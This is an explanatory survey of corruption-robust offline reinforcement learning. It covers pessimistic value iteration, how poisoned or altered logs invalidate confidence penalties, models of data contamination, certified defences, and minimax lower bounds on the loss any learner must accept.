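# Corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning: learning from poisoned or altered datasets

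## What does a pessimistic learner assume about its data, and how does corruption break that?

Offline reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that computes a decision rule from a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes, with no further trials. For example, a hospital with years of treatment records might want a better treatment policy without letting an algorithm experiment on patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory, lists clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as natural uses. In all three, the environment includes people, whom nobody can simulate accurately.

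Corruption-robust offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn a good policy when part of the logged data is wrong. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, list logging errors, distribution shift and deliberate manipulation as sources of corruption. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, add the case of human annotators who, by mistake or on purpose, give high ratings to a language model's harmful answers. According to Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, even algorithms designed for corrupted data still fail under some corruptions of the observations and some mixtures of corruptions.

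Most guarantees in offline reinforcement learning rely on pessimism, which means the learner values each action at the low end of the range consistent with the data. This works well on uncorrupted data if a certain condition holds, but altering a small number of records can break that condition.

### The decision process and the log

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each of H steps, the decision-maker observes a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s'. The probabilities of r and s' depend only on the current s and a. A policy π specifies an action in every state, and its return is the sum of the H rewards. The value function Vₕ(s) is a policy's expected sum of rewards from step h onward, starting in s, and Qₕ(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a.

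The Bellman backup ties the values at one step to the values at the next. For any guess f of what each state is worth,

(Bf)(s,a) = E[ r + f(s') | s, a ].

Someone who knew B could find the optimal policy by working backward from the last step, which has no later rewards to account for. The offline learner does not know B and has to estimate the backup from N logged transitions (s, a, r, s'). Theorists score the learned policy π̂ by its suboptimality, which is the expected return of some comparison policy π̃ minus that of π̂, both in the true environment.

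Real problems have too many states to estimate each one separately, so much of the theory assumes a linear MDP. In this model, each state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s,a) of dimension d. The expected reward is φ(s,a)ᵀθ and the transition probability is φ(s,a)ᵀμ(s'), with θ and μ unknown. The backup of any f is then φ(s,a)ᵀw for some vector w, so it can be estimated by linear regression with d coefficients. A small table of S states and A actions is the special case in which d = SA and each state-action pair has its own indicator feature.

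### How well the log covers the problem

Here ν is the distribution of state-action pairs in the clean data, and Σ is the d × d matrix E[φφᵀ] under ν. Most of the literature describes coverage with two numbers.

Uniform coverage holds at level ξ if the smallest eigenvalue of Σ is at least ξ, which means the data cover every direction in feature space. In the tabular case, the eigenvalues are the frequencies ν(s,a), so the largest possible ξ is the fraction of the data that comes from the rarest state-action pair. With 50 states and 4 actions there are 200 pairs, so ξ cannot exceed 0.005 even if the log covers them evenly. Few real logs are close to even. Doctors, for example, do not prescribe every drug to every kind of patient.

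Requiring data on every possible policy can be impractical for other reasons too. Jiang and Xie give the example of a deterministic tree in which each path is a policy. A binary tree 20 levels deep has about a million paths, so in any log, some path makes up at most a millionth of the trajectories, while the policy that follows that path takes it every time.

The relative condition number κ asks for much less. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it for one comparison policy π̃ as

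κ = sup over w of (wᵀ Σ̃ w) / (wᵀ Σ w),

where Σ̃ is the same kind of matrix as Σ, computed from the pairs that π̃ visits. In a table this becomes κ = max d(s,a)/ν(s,a), with d(s,a) the share of its time that π̃ spends on the pair. Suppose a good policy spends 2% of its steps on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the log. Then κ is at least 20. If the policy uses a pair that the log lacks entirely, κ is infinite.

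Each policy has its own κ, which makes single-policy coverage a reasonable requirement. The same log can give κ = 3 for a conventional treatment plan and infinity for an experimental one. A guarantee stated in terms of κ means that the learner will do nearly as well as any policy with a modest κ, but it doesn't cover other policies. Tran and colleagues use the same idea for problems with more features than records, and restrict the vectors w to those with few nonzero entries.

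### Pessimistic value iteration

Picking the action with the highest estimated value fails because rarely tried actions have noisy estimates, and the highest estimate tends to be one that noise has inflated. Suppose ten actions have true mean reward 0, and the log holds one sample of each with Gaussian noise of variance 1. At least one of those samples will exceed 1 with probability about 82%. An eleventh action with true mean 0.8 and thousands of records would then usually lose to one of these ten. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this effect spurious correlation because the chosen policy and the estimation error depend on the same data.

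Their remedy, pessimistic value iteration, subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) that grows as the evidence thins. (Papers usually call it the bonus, after a term with the opposite sign that rewards exploration in online learning.) The algorithm sets the value after the last step to zero and works backward. At each step h:

1. Regress r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s') on the features φ(s,a). The fitted function estimates the backup BV̂ₕ₊₁.
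2. Compute the penalty Γₕ(s,a) for every pair and subtract it from the fitted value.
3. Clip the result to lie between 0 and H − h + 1, the most reward that the remaining steps can give. This is Q̂ₕ.
4. In each state, let the policy take the action with the highest Q̂ₕ, and record that highest value as V̂ₕ.

For the linear MDP, the penalty is Γₕ(s,a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and β is a constant that depends on d, H and the desired confidence. In the tabular case, if that multiple is 1, the penalty reduces to β/√(n+1) for a state-action pair with n records. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023) interpret the inverse of φᵀΛ⁻¹φ as the effective number of samples in the direction φ in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, so the same intuition applies to problems without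 a table.

The central lemma goes as follows. Suppose that at every step and for every pair,

| estimated backup − true backup | ≤ Γₕ(s,a).

Then the suboptimality against the comparison policy is at most

2 × Σₕ E[ Γₕ(sₕ,aₕ) ], with the expectation over the states and actions that the comparison policy visits.

Jin and colleagues proved this for the optimal policy as the comparison, and Zhang and colleagues state it for an arbitrary one. The bound includes only the penalties along the comparison policy's own path, so poor data about everything else doesn't weaken it. Under single-policy coverage the expected penalty scales with √(dκ/N), so the loss shrinks to zero as an uncorrupted log grows.

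The proof shows where corruption causes a problem. Let ι be the true backup of V̂ₕ₊₁ minus Q̂ₕ, the amount by which the learner undervalues a state-action pair. Jin and colleagues show that the suboptimality is at most the sum of ι along the comparison policy's path minus the sum of ι along the learned policy's path. If the penalty Γ is valid, ι lies between 0 and 2Γ everywhere. The subtracted sum is then nonnegative and can be dropped, so the suboptimality is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the comparison policy's path.

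The proof uses validity in two places. The learner must not overvalue any state-action pair that the learned policy visits, and it can undervalue the pairs that the comparison policy visits by at most 2Γ. If the learner does overvalue some pairs, the loss rises with how often the learned policy visits them, and step 4 of the algorithm sends the policy to them.

The lemma applies only if the penalty Γ satisfies its condition. Setting Γ = H always does this, but makes the lemma useless. A useful penalty must satisfy the condition while staying small on well-covered pairs, which can be hard to achieve even with clean data. Tran and colleagues find that when features outnumber records, and only an unknown few of the features matter, a penalty that is valid at each pair separately becomes so large that the guarantee can break down. They instead estimate each policy's value pessimistically as a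 whole.

For ordinary linear MDPs, Jin and colleagues prove that the penalty above is valid with high probability if the data satisfy one assumption, which they call compliance. Compliance means that, given the state and action in a record, the reward and next state come from the true environment. The proof holds even if whoever collected the log chose actions badly, adaptively or with hostile intent, but altering the recorded rewards or next states violates the assumption.

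### When the interval excludes the truth

A single decision with H = 1 is enough to see the first failure. Take one state-action pair with rewards of 0 or 1 and a true mean of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie use as the starting point of their survey, says that with probability 1 − δ the average of n independent samples lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true mean. For 1,000 samples and 95% confidence this half-width is about 0.043. Now let someone change 10% of the samples from 0 to 1. The average moves up by 0.10, to about 0.6, and the interval runs from 0.557 to 0.643. The true value is outside it.

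With only 100 samples the half-width is about 0.136, and the interval still reaches down to the truth. The same corrupted share does more damage to the larger dataset:

| Samples | 95% half-width | Interval with 10% altered | Contains 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.464 to 0.736 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.557 to 0.643 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.586 to 0.614 | no |

The table assumes that the clean samples averaged exactly 0.5. At 1,000 samples, the interval could still contain the true mean if the clean average happened to fall below about 0.443, but Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance of that at no more than 0.15%. In general, the interval excludes the true mean once n exceeds ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the share of samples moved by a full unit. This happens at about 185 samples when ε is 10% and about 18,400 when it is 1%. Sampling noise shrinks as data accumulate but the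 shift does not, so a penalty that accounts only for noise must eventually become smaller than the shift.

Corruption can push the loss above the lemma's bound. Suppose a rival action has a true mean of 0.59 and 1,000 clean samples, which give it a lower bound of 0.547. The corrupted action has a true mean of 0.5 but a lower bound of 0.557, so the learner chooses it and loses 0.09 per decision. The lemma, applied as if the data were clean, gives a loss of at most 0.086. At 10,000 samples that bound would fall to 0.027, but an attacker could still cause a loss of almost 0.10.

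Corruption that makes a good action look worse does similar harm. Suppose the best action has a true mean reward of 0.9, and someone changes 10% of its 1,000 recorded rewards from 1 to 0. Its lower bound falls to 0.757, which is still below the true mean, so the learner has not overvalued any action. But an action with a true mean of 0.81 and 1,000 clean records now has a higher lower bound, 0.767, so the learner chooses it and again loses 0.09. This violates the other half of the condition, which limits undervaluation on the comparison policy's path.

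Ye and colleagues show that the same mechanism applies beyond averages of coin flips, to least-squares regression over a general class of functions. They split the squared distance between the fitted function and the true one, summed over the data, into a part that is never positive, a noise part and a corruption part. The noise part grows only with the logarithm of the size of the function class, while the corruption part can grow as fast as ζ, the total size of the changes. If a fixed share of records changes by a fixed amount, ζ grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and a confidence radius designed for noise becomes increasingly too small.

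Many pessimistic algorithms keep an explicit set of candidates instead of an interval. Jiang and Xie describe one that keeps every value function whose estimated Bellman error on the logged data is below a threshold, then scores each policy by the worst candidate in the set. On clean data, the true value function stays in the set because its Bellman error is zero, up to sampling noise. Altered records add error beyond that noise, and enough of them push the true function out of the set, so the algorithm then takes the worst case only over incorrect value functions.

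Sets of environment models can be more fragile still. In Jiang and Xie's version, the learner keeps each model whose average log-loss, −log P(s'|s,a), is close to the lowest in the class. Suppose one fabricated record shows a transition that is impossible in the true environment. The true model assigns it probability zero and so has infinite loss. That one record removes the true model from the set, however large the dataset, provided that some other model in the class gives every logged transition a positive probability. Practical methods reduce this problem by keeping probabilities above a positive minimum, but the example shows that the corrupted fraction alone need not indicate how much damage is possible.

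### Invented coverage

In the examples so far, the attacker distorted outcomes for actions the log already covered. An attacker who can write whole records can also fake coverage of other actions. Formal contamination models differ on whether they allow this, and the difference matters a good deal for pessimism.

If nobody tried a certain action in a certain state in a log of 100,000 transitions, a pessimistic learner gives that action the lowest possible value, 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose an attacker then replaces 400 records, 0.4% of the log, with fabricated ones in which this action earns a reward of 1. The action's average reward is now 1, the 95% half-width for 400 samples is about 0.068, and the lower bound rises from 0 to about 0.93. The linear penalty shrinks in the same way through Λ, from β with no records to β/√401, about a twentieth of β, with 400.

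Suppose the best honest action in that state has mean reward 0.9 and 50,000 records. Its lower bound is about 0.894, which is below the invented action's, so the learner picks the invented action. If that action actually earns no reward, the learner loses 0.9 on a single decision. The attacker could have achieved this with about 165 records instead of 400, or less than 0.2% of the log.

This corruption defeats pessimism's own safeguard. The penalty is meant to keep the learner away from actions without support, and it measures support by counting records. Under the clean distribution ν and the environment's true dynamics, every policy that takes the never-tried action has κ = ∞, so no guarantee covers such a policy. But the learner can observe neither ν nor the true dynamics. It computes its penalties from the corrupted log, where the action appears well documented.

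The attack needs only a small fraction of the data, because the lower bound depends on how many records a state-action pair has and hardly at all on their share of the log. Adding honest data about other actions therefore does not offset the fabricated records. In a log of ten million transitions, the same 400 records would be 0.004% of the data and would produce the same lower bound of 0.93.

In a problem with more than one step, an attacker can inflate value estimates without changing any rewards. A fabricated record can pair an ordinary reward with a false next state from which the log correctly shows high returns. The regression target is r + V̂ₕ₊₁(s'), so a false next state can shift it by almost the whole remaining return, while a false reward shifts it by at most 1. Each entry in such a record looks plausible on its own, and only the link between them is false. Once V̂ₕ is too high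 in one state, every uncorrupted record that leads into that state has an inflated target at the previous step, so the overestimate spreads backward through unaltered data.

Zhang and colleagues note that the hard part of learning without full coverage is building a valid penalty from corrupted data alone. Their repaired penalty requires an upper limit on the corrupted share. In the single-decision example above, widening the interval by 0.10 would restore its validity, but the interval would then never shrink below that width, however much data arrived.

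Neural methods have the same problem. Deep networks have no pointwise error bound comparable to the linear one, so implementations substitute heuristics such as the disagreement within an ensemble. When Yang and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the transitions in a simulated locomotion task, the performance of two leading ensemble methods, EDAC and MSG, dropped sharply.

### Altered logs and disturbances at deployment

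"Robust offline reinforcement learning" also refers to a different problem, and titles often do not show which problem a paper addresses. Ye and colleagues distinguish training-time attacks, in which someone corrupts part of the data, from test-time attacks, in which the data are clean but an adversary attacks the trained policy once it is deployed. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction and place work on distributional robustness in the test-time category.

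Suppose a warehouse robot learns from accurate logs recorded on dry floors but then has to work on wet ones. A distributionally robust method prepares for such a change by choosing a policy that does well under the worst transition probabilities within some distance of those it estimated. In the corruption setting, the floor stays the same, but someone has edited the logs so that a dangerous manoeuvre looks safe. Suboptimality is therefore measured in the original environment.

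Pessimistic and distributionally robust learners both choose a policy to maximise its worst-case return over a set of environments. A pessimistic learner's set reflects uncertainty about the true environment and shrinks as records accumulate. Distributional robustness instead uses the set to cover changes that might occur after training, so its size is a design choice that more data does not reduce.

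A fixed set of this kind can absorb a little corruption by accident. If it allows the mean reward to differ from the estimate by 0.10, it just includes the true value of 0.5 in the example with 1,000 samples. It does not help much against invented coverage, where the estimate is 1 and the truth is 0, because the learner would still value the fabricated action at 0.90. To include the truth, the set would have to allow every possible reward for every action, and the learner could then no longer use the log to prefer one action over another.

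## How is corruption of a dataset defined and measured?

To prove a guarantee against corruption, researchers have to specify what the adversary knows, which parts of the data can change, and how much can change in total. Statisticians call these assumptions a contamination model. A proof for the worst case within these limits also covers accidental corruption that stays within them.

### Huber's mixture and strong contamination

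Peter Huber proposed one of the earliest models in 1964. Each sample comes from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of interest and Q is any distribution the adversary likes. The adversary fixes Q without seeing the samples, and can add bad samples but cannot remove good ones. As *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) points out, the number of corrupted samples is then random. It averages εN but has no cap. With 1,000 samples and ε = 10%, it usually falls between about 80 and 120.

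*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a harsher model called strong contamination. The adversary inspects n clean samples and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points, where ε is below one half.

In the coin-flip example from the previous section, the true mean reward is 0.5 and ε is 10%. Under Huber's model, the adversary can only mix in ones, so the average rises to about 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Under strong contamination, the adversary can turn zeros into ones, which raises the average to the earlier figure of about 0.60.

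Most of that extra damage comes from removing honest samples. Diakonikolas and Kane also describe an adversary who never sees the samples but can shift their distribution by up to ε in total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. This adversary can swap a coin with mean 0.5 for one with mean 0.6, which does as much harm here as an adversary who sees the samples.

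Removal of data matters in offline reinforcement learning because the guarantees depend on coverage. Suppose a good policy relies on a state-action pair that makes up 0.5% of the log. Huber's model thins all the clean data evenly, so a 1% corruption rate leaves about 99% of that pair's records. A strong adversary can delete all of them by corrupting only 0.5% of the log.

### ε-contamination of logged transitions

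Zhang, Chen, Zhu and Sun brought the strong model into offline reinforcement learning in 2021. They start with N clean tuples (s, a, r, s'). The state-action pairs are independent draws from the data distribution ν, and the rewards and next states come from the true environment. For a given ε between 0 and 1, the adversary inspects these tuples and replaces any εN of them with arbitrary elements of

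S × A × ℝ × S,

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions and ℝ the real numbers. The learner receives the result. Clean and corrupted datasets therefore differ at no more than εN positions, and the learner does not know which.

The adversary can change the state, action, reward and next state in a tuple. By changing the state and action, it can make the dataset appear to cover state-action pairs that were never sampled. It can set the reward to any real number, even though true mean rewards lie between 0 and 1.

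Authors use the names of these models loosely. Zhang and colleagues mention Huber's model as their starting point, although their adversary sees the data before corrupting it. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) also uses Huber's name for an attacker who inspects preference data before changing it. In *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), "Huber ε-contamination" means that the adversary can replace the reward and next state but not the state or action.

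The paper adopts that last restriction for technical simplicity. It prevents an attacker from making the dataset appear to cover states and actions that it doesn't. The restriction is realistic for some logs. A shopping site has its own reliable record of which product it showed to whom, but anyone with a bot can fake the clicks.

A budget that counts corrupted records also doesn't limit how far each one can move. If an adversary changes one reward in 1,000 to a million, the average rises by about 1,000. A learner that knows the range of uncorrupted rewards can discard that record, so the adversary has to stay within the range. Diakonikolas and Kane warn that such pruning is not enough in high dimensions, where outliers can together shift the mean far even when none looks unusual on its own.

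Zhang and colleagues study how much bias corruption can cause in a Bellman backup by temporarily assuming that rewards and next states change by bounded amounts and state-action pairs stay intact. Each altered record shifts its regression target by at most 2H, so the whole attack shifts the targets by at most 2HεN in total. Bounding the total shift is close to measuring corruption by its total size.

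### Cumulative corruption

Ye and colleagues define corruption by its total size. In their setting, an adversary interferes while a collector gathers n trajectories of H steps each. At each step, the adversary sees the state and the collector's chosen action, then alters the reward and next state before the collector learns them. The collector continues from the altered state, so one change affects the rest of the trajectory.

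This makes it hard to count altered tuples. A record at step 50 may look different because the adversary changed it, or only because of a diversion at step 3. Ye and colleagues therefore compare Bellman backups. Let B be the true backup and Bᵢ the backup under the corrupted rewards and dynamics of trajectory i. For a function g that values next states between 0 and 1, the corruption of trajectory i at step h is

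ζᵢₕ = (Bg − Bᵢg)(sᵢₕ, aᵢₕ).

The cumulative corruption ζ is an upper limit on the sum of |ζᵢₕ| over all trajectories and steps. (Formally, each step has its own limit, and ζ is the sum of these limits.)

If the adversary raises an expected reward by 0.05, the gap is 0.05. If an action normally leads to states worth 0.3 on average and the adversary sends the collector to one worth 0.9, the gap is 0.6. If the next 97 steps follow the true dynamics, they add nothing to ζ, even if the trajectory looks unusual. A false next state also adds nothing if g gives it the same value as the true ones, so the size of an attack on the dynamics depends on which value function the learner is backing up.

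To compare this with a corrupted fraction, Ye and colleagues use the conversion

ε = ζ/(nH).

The log contains nH records. Rewards are scaled so that the total reward of a trajectory is at most 1. If the corrupted backups also stay between 0 and 1, each record contributes at most 1 to ζ, so corrupting a fraction ε of the records gives a ζ of at most εnH.

The conversion is exact only when every altered record has the largest possible gap. Take 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps, which make 100,000 records, and let ζ be 1,000. The formula gives ε = 1%. But the following attacks all have the same ζ:

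| Records altered | Gap in each | ζ | Fraction of records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100% |

So ζ/(nH) is the average gap per record. The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. Changing one reward in this log to a million corrupts 0.001% of the records but makes ζ about a million.

Ye and colleagues say that their formulation includes contamination of a fixed fraction of the data, but that their setting differs from that of Zhang and colleagues. Both claims are defensible. As a measure of size, ζ covers bounded errors in the rewards and dynamics of a fixed fraction of records. It also covers model misspecification, where the assumed model is slightly wrong everywhere, as in the last row of the table.

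The settings differ in timing and in what the adversary can change. An attacker who edits a finished log can insert actions that nobody took, such as the 400 fabricated records in the previous section. The definition of ζ covers only state-action pairs that the collector chose, but one could extend it to these records by summing the gaps between their outcomes and the true backups, which would give ζ = 400.

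An attacker can also bias a finished log by deleting records. If a log holds 500 zeros and 500 ones, removing 100 of the zeros raises the average from 0.5 to 0.556, although every remaining record is genuine. An attacker who interferes only during collection cannot discard records after seeing how they turned out. A guarantee in terms of ζ therefore does not necessarily hold against every attack that ε-contamination allows.

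### Tuples, trajectories and contributors

A corrupted fraction of 1% means different things depending on what one counts. Suppose a log has 10,000 trajectories of 100 steps, and faults alter 1% of the tuples independently. A trajectory escapes only if all 100 of its tuples do, so the share of trajectories with at least one altered tuple is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

That is about 6,300 trajectories. An adversary with the same budget of 10,000 tuples could place one in every trajectory and leave none clean.

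If the adversary can corrupt 1% of the trajectories instead, 9,900 of the 10,000 remain untouched. The corrupted trajectories contain up to 10,000 altered tuples, so a guarantee for 1% of tuples covers this attack when all trajectories have equal length. A guarantee for 1% of trajectories does not generally cover corruption of 1% of tuples, because independent faults reach 1% of the trajectories on average when they affect only about 0.01% of the tuples.

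Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose the unit for counting corruption according to when the attack happens. They count trajectories when the adversary interferes during collection, because one alteration can affect everything that follows. They count transitions when the adversary edits a finished dataset, because each edit changes only that transition. Tran and colleagues, however, count trajectories even for an attack after collection. Their adversary sees the collected dataset and then corrupts up to εN whole trajectories.

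Corruption can also be counted by data supplier. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers m agents that send data to a central server. A fraction α of them are Byzantine, which means they can collude and send any data in any quantity. The server knows which agent sent each record.

That knowledge restricts the adversary considerably. If each honest agent sends n samples with standard deviation σ, the agents' averages differ from the true mean by only about σ/√n, and a false average far from this cluster stands out. Chen and colleagues show that the error in estimating a mean is then of order

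(σ/√n) × (α + 1/√m),

up to logarithmic factors. With unlabelled samples, corruption leaves an error of order σα however much data arrive. Suppose 100 hospitals each send 10,000 outcomes of the same treatment, and 5% of the hospitals are dishonest. Ignoring constants and logarithms, source labels reduce the part of the error due to corruption from 0.05σ to 0.0005σ.

This improvement requires honest agents to sample from the same distribution. If patients at different hospitals respond differently to the treatment, the honest averages spread out and a false average is easier to hide. Very large contributors do not help much, because the algorithm cuts the largest 2αm batches down to the size of the next largest in case any of them are fake. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can fully exploit a few huge honest batches.

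### What reading the data adds

An adversary who sees the log can exploit chance variation in it. Suppose 4,000 records are drawn uniformly at random from 200 state-action pairs, so that each pair has 20 records on average. The pair with the fewest records will usually have only nine or ten. The adversary can remove that pair from the dataset by replacing just those records, about 0.25% of the data. An adversary who knows only the distribution has to choose a pair without seeing the counts and should expect to replace about 20 records.

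Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, examined how much this advantage matters in general. Their oblivious adversary must choose how to corrupt the distribution before the sample is drawn, while the adaptive adversary sees the sample first. Both have the same budget and can make the same kinds of change. They asked whether an algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary can be made to withstand the adaptive one.

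Their answer is to collect a much larger sample, draw n records from it at random, and run the original algorithm on those. The adaptive adversary sees the large sample but cannot predict which records will survive the draw, so knowing its accidents is of little use. The results under the two adversaries then differ in probability by at most τ, provided that the larger sample has size of order

n⁴ (ln k)² / τ⁴,

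where k is the largest number of values that any one record could take after corruption.

For n = 1,000 the first factor alone is a trillion, so the theorem is mostly about what is possible in principle. Some increase is unavoidable, as Blanc and Valiant show with the task of estimating how many values a uniform distribution takes, out of a million possible ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about a thousand samples are enough if an oblivious adversary removes data, but about a million are needed if the adversary is adaptive. They also cite later work on a task with an infinite domain, where a finite sample is enough against the oblivious adversary but no finite sample is enough against the adaptive one.

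The theorem assumes independent samples. The clean tuples in Zhang and colleagues' model are independent, but trajectories from a collector who adapts to earlier results are not. Keeping the log secret would in any case not remove the basic problem, because the minimum loss that Zhang and colleagues prove for every algorithm holds even against an oblivious adversary who changes only rewards.

### Counting changes for a certificate

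A certificate is a computed proof that a policy's action or return holds up under any poisoning of at most a stated size. It usually gives that size as a number of changes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, a method for certifying policies, use the symmetric difference between the clean dataset D and the poisoned dataset D̃:

|D \ D̃| + |D̃ \ D|.

Corruption can be measured as the number of trajectories that appear in the original dataset or the corrupted one, but not both. Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one change. Replacing a trajectory counts as two, because it removes the old one and adds a new one.

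Counting a replacement as two changes suits the method of Wu and colleagues. It assigns each trajectory to one of many partitions by a rule that depends only on that trajectory, then trains a separate policy on each partition. Adding or removing a trajectory affects one policy, while replacing one can affect two, because the new trajectory may fall in a different partition from the old one.

Liu and colleagues count an addition, a deletion or an alteration as one change each. The symmetric difference counts an alteration as two changes, a deletion and an addition, so a certificate of size 20 covers 20 altered trajectories under their convention but only 10 under the symmetric difference. Comparing either count with ε-contamination also requires the size of the dataset, because ε is a fraction. Ten replacements are 1% of 1,000 trajectories and 0.01% of 100,000.

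### Which model fits which threat

| Model | Adversary's knowledge | What can change | Unit | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber's mixture | The distribution, but not the sample | Adds arbitrary samples | Sample | Fraction ε on average |
| ε-contamination, Zhang and colleagues | The full clean dataset | State, action, reward and next state | Tuple | At most εN |
| Cumulative corruption, Ye and colleagues | The current state and action, during collection | Reward and next state | Gap in the Bellman backup | Total gap ζ |
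| Trajectory corruption, Tran and colleagues | The full clean dataset | Everything in a trajectory | Trajectory | At most εN |
| Byzantine agents, Chen and colleagues | Unrestricted, with collusion | Everything a dishonest agent sends | Contributor | Fraction α of agents |
| Symmetric difference, Wu and colleagues | Unrestricted | Adds, removes or replaces trajectories | Trajectory | K changes, with a replacement counting as two |

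The model that fits a sensor fault depends on the fault. A sensor that fails at random, whatever the robot is doing, matches Huber's mixture. A sensor that always reads slightly high corrupts every record, so a fraction-based model would put ε at 100%, while the cumulative measure would add up nH small errors. A camera that fails in bright sunlight destroys clean records from particular states, which ε-contamination allows for but Huber's mixture does not. If the faulty reading also feeds the controller during collection, later actions change too, and it makes more sense to count trajectories or use ζ.

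The Byzantine model is the natural choice for a malicious contributor if the log reliably records who sent each piece of data. The model fails if one person can open hundreds of accounts, because the fraction of corrupted sources, α, is then no longer small. If there are no reliable source labels, the trajectory model fits a contributor who uploads complete episodes.

A compromised data store is closest to ε-contamination, since the intruder can read the log and rewrite any field. If the intruder can also insert and delete records, the counting measures used for certificates fit better. A small corruption budget, such as 1%, is hard to justify here because an intruder with full write access has no obvious reason to stay within it.

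A limit on ε would have to come from outside the stored data, such as from an audit against original records. If at least 1% of the records were corrupted, an audit of 500 randomly chosen records would miss the corruption less than 1% of the time. The smallest invented-coverage attack in the previous section used about 165 fabricated records in a log of 100,000, and the same audit would miss it about 44% of the time.

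## How much performance must be lost, whatever the algorithm?

Suppose an audit has shown that at most 0.5% of a log is corrupt. Even the best possible learner may then have to accept a loss, because the corrupted log can fit two environments that call for different policies. Zhang and colleagues worked out how large that loss is. For linear MDPs with d features and H steps, they proved that

min over (L, ν) of max over (M, f) of SubOpt(π̂, π*) = Ω(dHε).

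Here L is the learning algorithm, ν the distribution of the clean data, M the environment, f the adversary's rule for altering records and π* the optimal policy. Ω(dHε) means at least some constant multiple of dHε. The result is a minimax lower bound, meaning that for every learner there is some environment, and some corruption within the budget, under which it loses at least this much.

The theorem applies even if the learner chooses both how the data are collected and how they are used, although it must make both choices before knowing the environment. The bound does not depend on the number of records N, so it holds however much data the learner has. The adversary needs to change only the rewards, so protecting the recorded states and actions from tampering would not remove the loss.

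### Two explanations for one log

The proof uses a small table of S states and A actions, for which d = SA. Its main idea takes five steps:

1. The shares of the SA pairs in the log add up to 1, so the rarest pair (s,a) has a share ν(s,a) of at most 1/(SA). This is the pigeonhole principle.
2. The adversary spends the whole budget of εN alterations on that pair. The corrupted share of the pair's own records is then ε/ν(s,a), which is at least SAε.
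3. With rewards of 0 or 1, this can move the pair's average reward by SAε.
4. The environment contains a rival action whose mean reward lies halfway between the pair's true mean and its altered one.
5. The log now has two explanations. Either it is clean and the pair beats the rival, or it is corrupt and the rival beats the pair.

If a log of 10,000 transitions covers 100 state-action pairs evenly, each pair has 100 records. With ε = 0.5%, the adversary can alter 50 records in the whole log. When rewards are 0 or 1, a pair with a true mean reward of 0.25 has about 25 ones and 75 zeros. If the adversary changes 50 of those zeros to ones, half of the pair's records are corrupt and its average reward rises to about 0.75.

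A rival action has a mean reward of 0.5. A learner that picks the altered pair loses 0.25 per decision if the log is corrupted, and one that picks the rival loses 0.25 if the log is clean and the pair's mean reward really is 0.75. Choosing between them with equal probability loses 0.125 on average in each world, and no rule can make the larger of the two average losses smaller.

More data of the same kind would not help, because the adversary's budget grows with the log. Collecting data less evenly would make the problem worse, because some other pair would then have a share below 1% and be easier to corrupt.

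In the full proof, given in the paper's appendix, the adversary lowers rewards instead of raising them. Raising an average makes two logs look alike, but it doesn't make their probabilities match exactly, which the proof requires. The appendix therefore compares a world in which the rare pair never gives a reward with one in which it gives a reward with probability SAε, and the adversary changes every such reward to zero. In the example, the rival would give a reward a quarter of the time, and the rare pair would give one half the time in the second world. The learner would see 100 zeros for the pair in both worlds, so no statistical test could tell them apart.

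The attack works only if the corruption budget is large enough to erase every reward on the rare pair. The proof gives a probability of at least 1/2 that the pair has no more records than expected, and another 1/2 that those records contain no more rewards than expected, which together give the theorem's probability of 1/4. The adversary can choose the rule "erase all rewards on this pair" knowing only ν, so the bound holds even against an oblivious adversary who never reads the log.

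Ordinary pessimism gives no protection against the erasing attack, since avoiding an action that has never paid is exactly what pessimism recommends.

### Where the factor H comes from

A single decision loses an amount of order SAε. Zhang and colleagues multiply this loss by H by building an environment in which the agent can collect the disputed reward repeatedly. The states form a tree. In the upper levels, half of the actions lead to child states and the other half loop back to the same state. At the bottom level, every action loops back. The agent moves down the tree to the state it prefers and then repeats one action until the episode ends.

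This yields a factor of H only if the walk is short, so the proof requires S ≤ (A/2)^(H/2). With 4 actions and 20 steps, that allows a tree of ten levels and 1,023 states. The agent can reach any state in at most nine moves, which leaves at least 11 steps to collect rewards.

The written argument has a small gap. It uses the rarest pair in the tree, which could be a move to a child state. An agent can make such a move only once per episode, so it could not collect its reward repeatedly. Using the rarest loop instead fixes this. At least half of the pairs are loops, so the rarest loop has a share of at most 2/(SA), and the bound weakens by no more than a factor of two.

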